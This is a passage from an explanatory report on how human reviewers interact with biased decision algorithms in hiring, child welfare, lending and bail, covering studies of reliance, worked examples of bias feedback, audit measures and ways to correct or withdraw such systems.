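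Participants followed both AIs only weakly, and to the same extent. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did by making their own choices. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

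| | Effect on choices by gender | Effect on choices by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Bias against men disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Discriminatory AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals followed the advice much less closely than the online volunteers in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Professional experience may be one reason, but the applicants in this experiment also differed in several visible ways, and participants earned more money for choosing well. Both the professionals and the volunteers knew that no real job or loan depended on their choices.

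### How weak reliance can still produce a biased result

An invented example shows how people can mostly ignore an AI and still end up with its bias. If participants would otherwise choose each applicant half the time, a rate of 55% means that the AI decides about one choice in ten:

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 50% = 55%

Now take 1,000 pairs, each with an equally good man and woman. Without AI, people choose the woman 52% of the time. The discriminatory AI recommends her in only 10% of the pairs. People follow it in a tenth of their decisions and otherwise choose as before, so the share of women chosen is:

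0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 52% = 47.8%

| Who decides | Women chosen in 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 520 |
| People with the discriminatory AI | 478 |
| The discriminatory AI alone | 100 |

A slight preference for women has become a slight preference for men. The AI affects few decisions, but it pushes nearly all of those in the same direction, while people's own preferences partly cancel each other out.

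People in this example were also far less biased than the AI would have been on its own. The Commission's summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment is strong evidence that oversight did not prevent discrimination. It does not show that the professionals made the AI's bias worse, and their reluctance to follow the advice probably limited the damage.

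The SCHUFA test can also miss biased scores when reliance is weak. If a bank followed a score in one decision out of ten, it would hardly be drawing strongly on it, so the score would probably fall outside Article 22 even if it turned thousands of decisions against one group.

The same arithmetic does not explain the effect of the fair AI. If people followed a neutral tool in a tenth of their decisions, the number of women chosen would fall only from 520 to 518, but in the experiment the bias against men disappeared. Participants could see that the fair AI treated gender as irrelevant, which may have reminded them to do the same, though that would not explain why the bias against Italians remained.

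Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. The professionals discriminated in line with their preferences, but the AI did not strengthen this tendency. It might have done so if they had used it to justify choices they already wanted to make. The paper's conclusion describes participants as following the discriminatory AI more often when it matched their preferences, but the results give weaker support for such selective adherence than this suggests.

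Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. When fairness and their employer's interests conflicted, participants put their employer first. They saw their role as representing the company and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and said they seldom found out whether a decision had been right. A group of 13 volunteers cannot represent the whole profession, but their answers suggest that staff may not use their power to override an AI if they think their employer would disapprove.

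### More balanced lists at a Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found a more encouraging result in 58,765 real recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The company's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact about 23 of them for each vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates recommended by AI, which they can use or skip before searching the database themselves.

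Kaya and Bogers compared the methods using a version of the impact ratio, calculated from everyone with a CV in the database.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, if recruiters had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.854 |
| – of these, found on the list | 0.791 |
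| – of these, found in later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters who used the list and then searched for more candidates produced the most balanced results. The AI's top picks were the least balanced, perhaps because its training data came partly from years when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs. Jobindex now hides both, but if that explanation is right, the model still reflects how they influenced recruiters' choices.

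It is harder to say why the combination did better than recruiters alone, because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the vacancy seemed. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 for jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where they skipped it. Recruiters had not influenced these picks, so the two sets of jobs must have differed. The gap between the two sets, about 0.03, is nearly as large as the 0.04 improvement that the combination seemed to bring.

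The ratio in the later searches may be high partly because more suitable women than men were left to find. Suppose 20 men and 20 women would suit a job, and a recruiter contacts 12 of the men and eight of the women from the AI's list. Eight men and 12 women are left, so even a search that ignores gender will tend to find more women than men.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention led to fairer choices, because the ratio of women to men rose at each step, from the CVs recruiters viewed to those they opened to the people they contacted. That is plausible, but the AI's top picks were also more balanced than its full list of 100, without any human deliberation. The women on a list may have been better matches, on average, than the men. Recruiters also could not see candidates' gender directly, so they had little opportunity to correct an imbalance on purpose unless they inferred gender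 from the CVs. In firms where names are visible, reviewers might add their own bias.

A balanced list may also be unfair. The main ratios compare everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job. Within fields, the ratio ranged from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. Kaya and Bogers did not know whom employers hired, but more balanced lists did not receive fewer positive replies from candidates.

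### Child-welfare staff who corrected the scores

Stronger evidence that reviewers can recognise an algorithm's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, hotline staff decide whether the county should investigate. A tool uses county records to give them a risk score from 1 to 20.

A technical fault temporarily gave the tool some incorrect inputs, so staff saw the wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied these cases and found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. Staff did use the tool, since their decisions changed after the county introduced it.

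*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, covered four years of decisions by the county's hotline staff. If the algorithm had decided alone, the share of reports selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they weighed the whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm missed.

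The 20-point figure is hypothetical, because the county did not let the algorithm decide alone. A smaller gap does not prove that staff made better decisions, since they could have narrowed it by leaving some Black children in danger or by investigating more white families without good reason. The findings on accuracy were mixed, and the county has limited evidence about children in the families it did not investigate. Still, these were real decisions by experienced staff, and they show that reviewers can reduce an algorithm's disparity.

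### What the more successful reviewers had

Part of the difference between these results may come from what reviewers knew and what they could do.

| Setting | What reviewers had beyond the AI's output | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission experiment | Nothing extra with the discriminatory AI; applicants' gender and nationality with the fair one | Choose one of two applicants |
| Jobindex | Their own reading of the vacancy and their own searches | Skip the list, choose from it or add other people |
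| Allegheny County | The caller's account of what had happened | Recommend an investigation or not, sometimes with a supervisor's approval |

In the Commission experiment, the researchers deliberately showed participants all the information the AI had. The discriminatory AI used everything participants saw about the applicants, and the fair AI used everything except gender and nationality. Participants could therefore disagree with either AI only about how much each characteristic should count. The hotline staff, by contrast, could notice that a low score did not fit what a caller had just told them. The recruiter at the engineering firm would have a similar advantage only after opening the CV, which might explain that the applicant had spent her career break running a charity's building project.

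Extra information helps less if reviewers share the model's bias. Someone who knows a family will sometimes notice when a technical fault has produced a wrong score, but a recruiter who distrusts career breaks will see nothing wrong with a low score given for one. The hotline staff may have reduced the racial gap partly because they knew the algorithm's limitations and did not think its scores were better than their own judgement.

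Hotline staff corrected scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but burdensome overrides can discourage staff elsewhere. Requiring approval may do less harm when supervisors are willing to listen. The employer's attitude could also matter. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 because it did not want recruiters to take gender into account. If staff tend to put their employer's wishes first, as the professionals in the Commission's interviews did, a clear policy like this may influence their decisions more than a general power to override.

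A more accurate AI can also weaken review. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better, apparently because they stopped paying attention. If the engineering firm improves its model, the recruiter may become less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

No study here varied these conditions at random, so they are likely but unproven explanations. An organisation can check its own reviewers by comparing the model's recommendations with the final decisions for each group. Hiding personal details can make this comparison harder. Kaya and Bogers had to infer many candidates' gender from their first names because Jobindex had stopped asking for it. An organisation also needs a legal basis to process data on ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendments to the AI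 Act extend one to organisations that use high-risk systems, where the processing is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias.

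## How to detect and interrupt the feedback

To stop a bias from reinforcing itself, an organisation first has to find out where it enters. The engineering firm could measure, separately for men and women, whom the model recommends, whom the recruiter interviews, and how well the people hired do the job. If a gap appears in the recommendations, the firm should examine the model and its data, but if it appears only in the interviews, the firm should examine the recruiter's decisions. Job performance helps to show whether either the model or the recruiter was right. If the women hired regularly do better than men with the same scores, the firm may have been holding women to a higher standard.

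Overall figures can miss disparities within subgroups, as an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency illustrates. The agency's staff search a commercial platform for candidates and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall, men's and women's outcomes were statistically indistinguishable, but for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs, the impact ratio for women was 0.786. This was one of many subgroups tested, and the ratio is only just below the 0.8 threshold, but the gap was statistically significant.

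The gaps also changed over time. The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of 2022 alone would have missed most of the earlier gap. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers found that for jobs where recruiters used the AI's list, women's representation improved over 27 months at every stage they measured. If the company had introduced a remedy halfway through, it might have credited the remedy with a change that was already under way.

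Some gaps in the data make it impossible to calculate a rate. The Barcelona data included nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency also kept no record of the keywords its staff searched for or the candidates the platform left out, and it did not systematically collect employers' final decisions.

### Two measures of reliance

Comparing rates by group can show that the recruiter departs from the model, but not which of them was right. For that, the firm needs two further measures:

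Wrong advice followed = wrong recommendations the recruiter accepts / all wrong recommendations
Right advice rejected = right recommendations the recruiter overrides / all right recommendations

Researchers call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured them. It explains that agreement with an AI is, on its own, weak evidence of appropriate reliance, because it includes both good advice that people accepted and bad advice that they failed to catch.

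In this invented example, the model assesses 500 men and 500 women. All its mistakes are recommendations to reject someone suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 450 | 450 |
| Right advice rejected | 45 (10%) | 45 (10%) |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 (30%) | 40 (80%) |
| Overall agreement | 84% | 89% |

The recruiter overturns the model's decision for 35 of the 50 men it wrongly rejects, but for only ten of the 50 women. An audit of the model alone would miss this difference, because the model makes the same number of mistakes about each group. The overall figures don't reveal it either. The model is right 90% of the time and the recruiter agrees with it 86.5% of the time, which looks like sensible trust.

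People can make more correct decisions overall while overriding less of an AI's wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw explanations and separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. The fuller display raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. Accuracy rose mostly because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. The drop in overrides across all versions of the display could be due to chance, although the separate assessments on their own reduced overrides significantly.

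Published rates of over-reliance on AI are hard to compare because researchers divide by different totals. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports a rate of 1.7% of all the times people started with the right answer. The rate rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

The engineering firm does not know which of its model's rejections were wrong. It could ask experienced staff to grade a random sample of CVs without seeing the scores, but those staff may share the model's bias. Interviewing some of the people the model rejects would give better evidence.

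Researchers have seldom tested remedies for feedback over more than one round. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy with repeated retraining or on live users. Of these, 22 concerned recommender systems, and 13 measured only performance, not fairness. Most of the evidence on remedies in hiring, lending and policing is therefore indirect.

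### Interviewing people the model would reject

Suppose the firm has 300 applicants and 90 interview places, and gives nine of the places to people drawn at random from the 210 below the cutoff. Each of the nine represents about 23 rejected applicants, and the developer can weight their results accordingly when training the next model. If 10% of the rejected applicants were suitable, there would be an almost 40% chance that none of the nine was, so the firm would have to pool results from many vacancies.

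An organisation can learn faster by choosing the people it is least sure about. Suppose a model estimates that one applicant has a 20% chance of being hired after an interview, with a plausible range of 17% to 23%, and that another, with an unusual background, has a 15% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%. A standard model ranks the first applicant higher, but an exploring model ranks applicants by the top of the range and so chooses the second. As the firm interviews more people with that background, the range narrows and the advantage disappears. A lender using this rule would have kept lending to the group in which three of the first 20 borrowers defaulted, because 20 loans were too few to rule out a repayment rate above 90%.

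*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested both kinds of model on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees even though the researchers kept updating it with new results. The exploring model more than doubled that share. It needed about 3.7 interviews for each hire, which was more than the standard model's 3.1 but far fewer than the recruiters' ten. Versions of the models that could not see race, ethnicity or gender also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

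These figures come from a reconstruction, not a live trial. The company had never interviewed many of the people the models chose, so Li and colleagues estimated their chances from similar people it had interviewed. The company assigned applicants at random to recruiters who varied in leniency. Using this variation, the researchers found no sign that recruiters had been screening out weak candidates in ways the data missed. The models also learned to predict whom the company would hire, so any bias among its interviewers would remain.

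The employer pays for the extra interviews, and if places are limited, some applicants with higher scores miss out on an interview. These drawbacks seem modest, but exploration is harder to justify when a mistake can do serious harm. A borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan may end up with a worse credit record, and a court that released high-risk defendants at random could endanger other people. An organisation can limit the harm by exploring just below its cutoff and never refusing anyone at random, but it will then learn little about the people with the lowest scores.

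### Keeping some decisions free of AI

The firm could also hide the score for a random half of its applicants. This is easier to defend than deciding at random, because a person still decides every case. It also avoids part of the selective labels problem.

Suppose 2,000 people apply and are randomly divided into two equal groups. The recruiter chooses 300 from each to interview, using scores for only one group. Of those interviewed, 105 prove suitable in the group with scores and 120 in the other. Nobody knows how many suitable people applied, but the number should be about the same in both groups, so the scores led the recruiter to miss about 15 more suitable people. The interviewers must not know who had a score, because that could influence their verdict.

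*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At randomly chosen hearings, a judge saw a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not, so the high rate of agreement does not by itself show heavy reliance. The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong. This fits the findings of *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, which concludes that such aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

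A comparison group can also show that a tool helps. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 cases in an American child protection agency. For randomly chosen families, the staff who decided which reports to investigate could consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those families, although staff did not investigate more families overall. Hospitals record admissions whether or not anyone investigates the family, so the decisions being tested did not affect how this outcome was measured.

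Staff who had the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable increase in harm. Only about 4% of the children were Black, so this result is less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the tool, but the reductions were not statistically significant.

In that trial, the children in the comparison group were worse off, because their families' cases were handled without a tool that turned out to prevent injuries. The agency could not have known this beforehand, and if the tool had been harmful, the children in the group that used it would have suffered instead. Randomising is fair only while there is real doubt about whether cases go better with the tool or without it, so an organisation should decide in advance what evidence would end the trial.

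Hiding scores case by case can also miss bias that recruiters have learned from the scores. A recruiter may apply that bias to CVs without scores, and decisions on CVs with and without scores will then look alike. To detect this inherited bias, the firm would have to switch off the scores for whole weeks or whole offices. That makes the comparison less precise, since a firm with ten offices has only ten units to compare, however many people apply.

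### Marking the labels that AI influenced

The firm recorded the woman with the career break as "rejected at screening", although nobody had read her CV. The software could instead store whether the recruiter saw a score, whether they opened the CV and whether they changed their mind. Her entry would then read "not assessed". Developers could leave such entries out of the training data or give them less weight. They could also test each new model only against judgements people made without AI.

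This requires little software work but may leave the developer with far fewer usable records, and it is largely untested. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep records, and Punzi and colleagues have turned its requirements into a checklist for recruitment systems, but they leave measuring its effect to future work.

There is evidence from a related setting that changing what passes from one round to the next can reduce bias. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, showed people 100 green and blue dots for a second and asked which colour was more common. Participants earned a bonus for every dot of one colour, which biased them towards seeing more of it. In the social networks, each wave of participants also saw the previous wave's answers.

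| Condition | Chose the colour with the bonus | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| In a network | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| In a network with resampling | 54.5% | 62.1% |

Seeing other people's answers made participants more accurate but also more biased. A resampling algorithm estimated each person's bias and passed on more of the answers that were under-represented in their network. This removed most of the extra bias and kept nearly all of the extra accuracy. Like the correction for police patrols in the urn model, the algorithm did not require the right answers.

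Resampling needed a more balanced population to match. Half of the networks favoured green and half favoured blue, so the two biases roughly cancelled out. But if every recruiter at the engineering firm dislikes career breaks, resampling their decisions to match the firm's average would preserve the bias. Hardy and colleagues also caution that their networks were small and simple, and that the method may work less well on subjects tied to people's identities.

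### Judging before seeing the score

If the recruiter rates each CV before seeing the score, the score cannot anchor that first rating, and the firm can later see what the score changed. Von Felten and colleagues describe four possible results when either the person or the AI is wrong at first: a person who starts out right can keep that answer or switch to the AI's wrong one, and a person who starts out wrong can accept or refuse the AI's correction. Without the first rating, the firm cannot tell a recruiter's own mistake from one the AI caused.

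Having people answer before they see the AI's answer works well for measurement, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. It is less certain to protect people from bias. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which "cognitive forcing", which means making advice harder to accept without thinking, reduced over-reliance but took more effort. Yet people learned a network's bias about sad faces even though they had always answered first.

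If the recruiter had to rate every CV before seeing its AI score, 300 CVs would take 20 hours rather than six. The firm could instead ask for first ratings on 30 CVs chosen at random, which would take two hours and still show how much the scores change the recruiter's ratings. A recruiter in a hurry might enter any number to reveal the score, so the firm would also have to check that the first ratings were genuine.

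### Checking overrides for bias

Suppose 100 men and 100 women score below the cutoff, and the recruiter interviews 20 of the men and five of the women anyway. The men are four times as likely to benefit, but a manager who sees only the overall override rate of 12.5% could be reassured that the recruiter thinks independently. A reviewer should compare applicants with similar scores and qualifications, since the men may have been closer to the cutoff. The reviewer also has to compare recruiters with each other, because in Kentucky most of the racial difference in responses to the bail recommendation came from differences between judges.

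More overrides would not necessarily be better. In the used-car experiment, people overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all their decisions and wrong advice in only 9.7%. Staff may also stop overriding if they know that a manager will read every override, and applicants they would have rescued from a wrong rejection would then stay rejected. The firm could avoid singling out overrides by also reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations. None of the experiments described here tested whether this proposed review makes later overrides fairer.

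### Expiry dates and withdrawal

Most systems stay in use until somebody decides to stop them. With an expiry date, a system switches off unless the organisation shows that it still works and treats people fairly. A review date is weaker because it can be missed, as with the British visa profiles that were overdue for review. Expiry dates are also only a proposal, but research on how organisations abandon algorithms suggests how to make them work.

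*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended with an organisation abandoning the system. Most of these organisations decided this themselves, often after public criticism. Oregon's human services department dropped a child welfare tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Going through the courts took much longer. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement. If a system had an expiry date, the organisation would have to justify keeping it, and critics would not have to prove harm first. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documents, so their sample can't show how often campaigns succeed.

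Standalone products such as chatbots were easier to abandon than algorithms that other procedures depended on. When courts ruled against systems for allocating care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend planning and budgeting for a replacement from the start. This means paying to keep staff trained for work they may never do, but without them, people who depend on the service may have to wait if the system expires.

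A product withdrawn in one place may also remain in use elsewhere. The predictive policing company PredPol kept contracts with dozens of American cities after others had dropped it. It changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software, and another company later acquired some of its technology.

### Correcting records and compensating people

After withdrawing a model, the firm still has the model's old decisions on file. It can mark them so that they are not used to train the next model, but to find out which rejected applicants were suitable, somebody has to reread their CVs. The firm should also keep the original scores next to the corrections, because people may need them to prove what happened, as transplant patients did when they applied to have lost waiting time restored.

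Organisations rarely reopen old decisions. In most cases where an organisation used an algorithm and then abandoned it, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the organisation had reconsidered the results. Employers did not screen rejected CVs again, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. But the Idaho settlement restored people's original care budgets, and after protests in 2020, British exam boards withdrew the A-level grades an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. The boards already had those assessments for every pupil, whereas the engineering firm has no alternative on record for its applicants.

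Compensation does not change a model's training data, but it can repair some of the harm that a better model would not undo. It was also rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others affected similarly received nothing. The organisation that developed the algorithm did not contribute.
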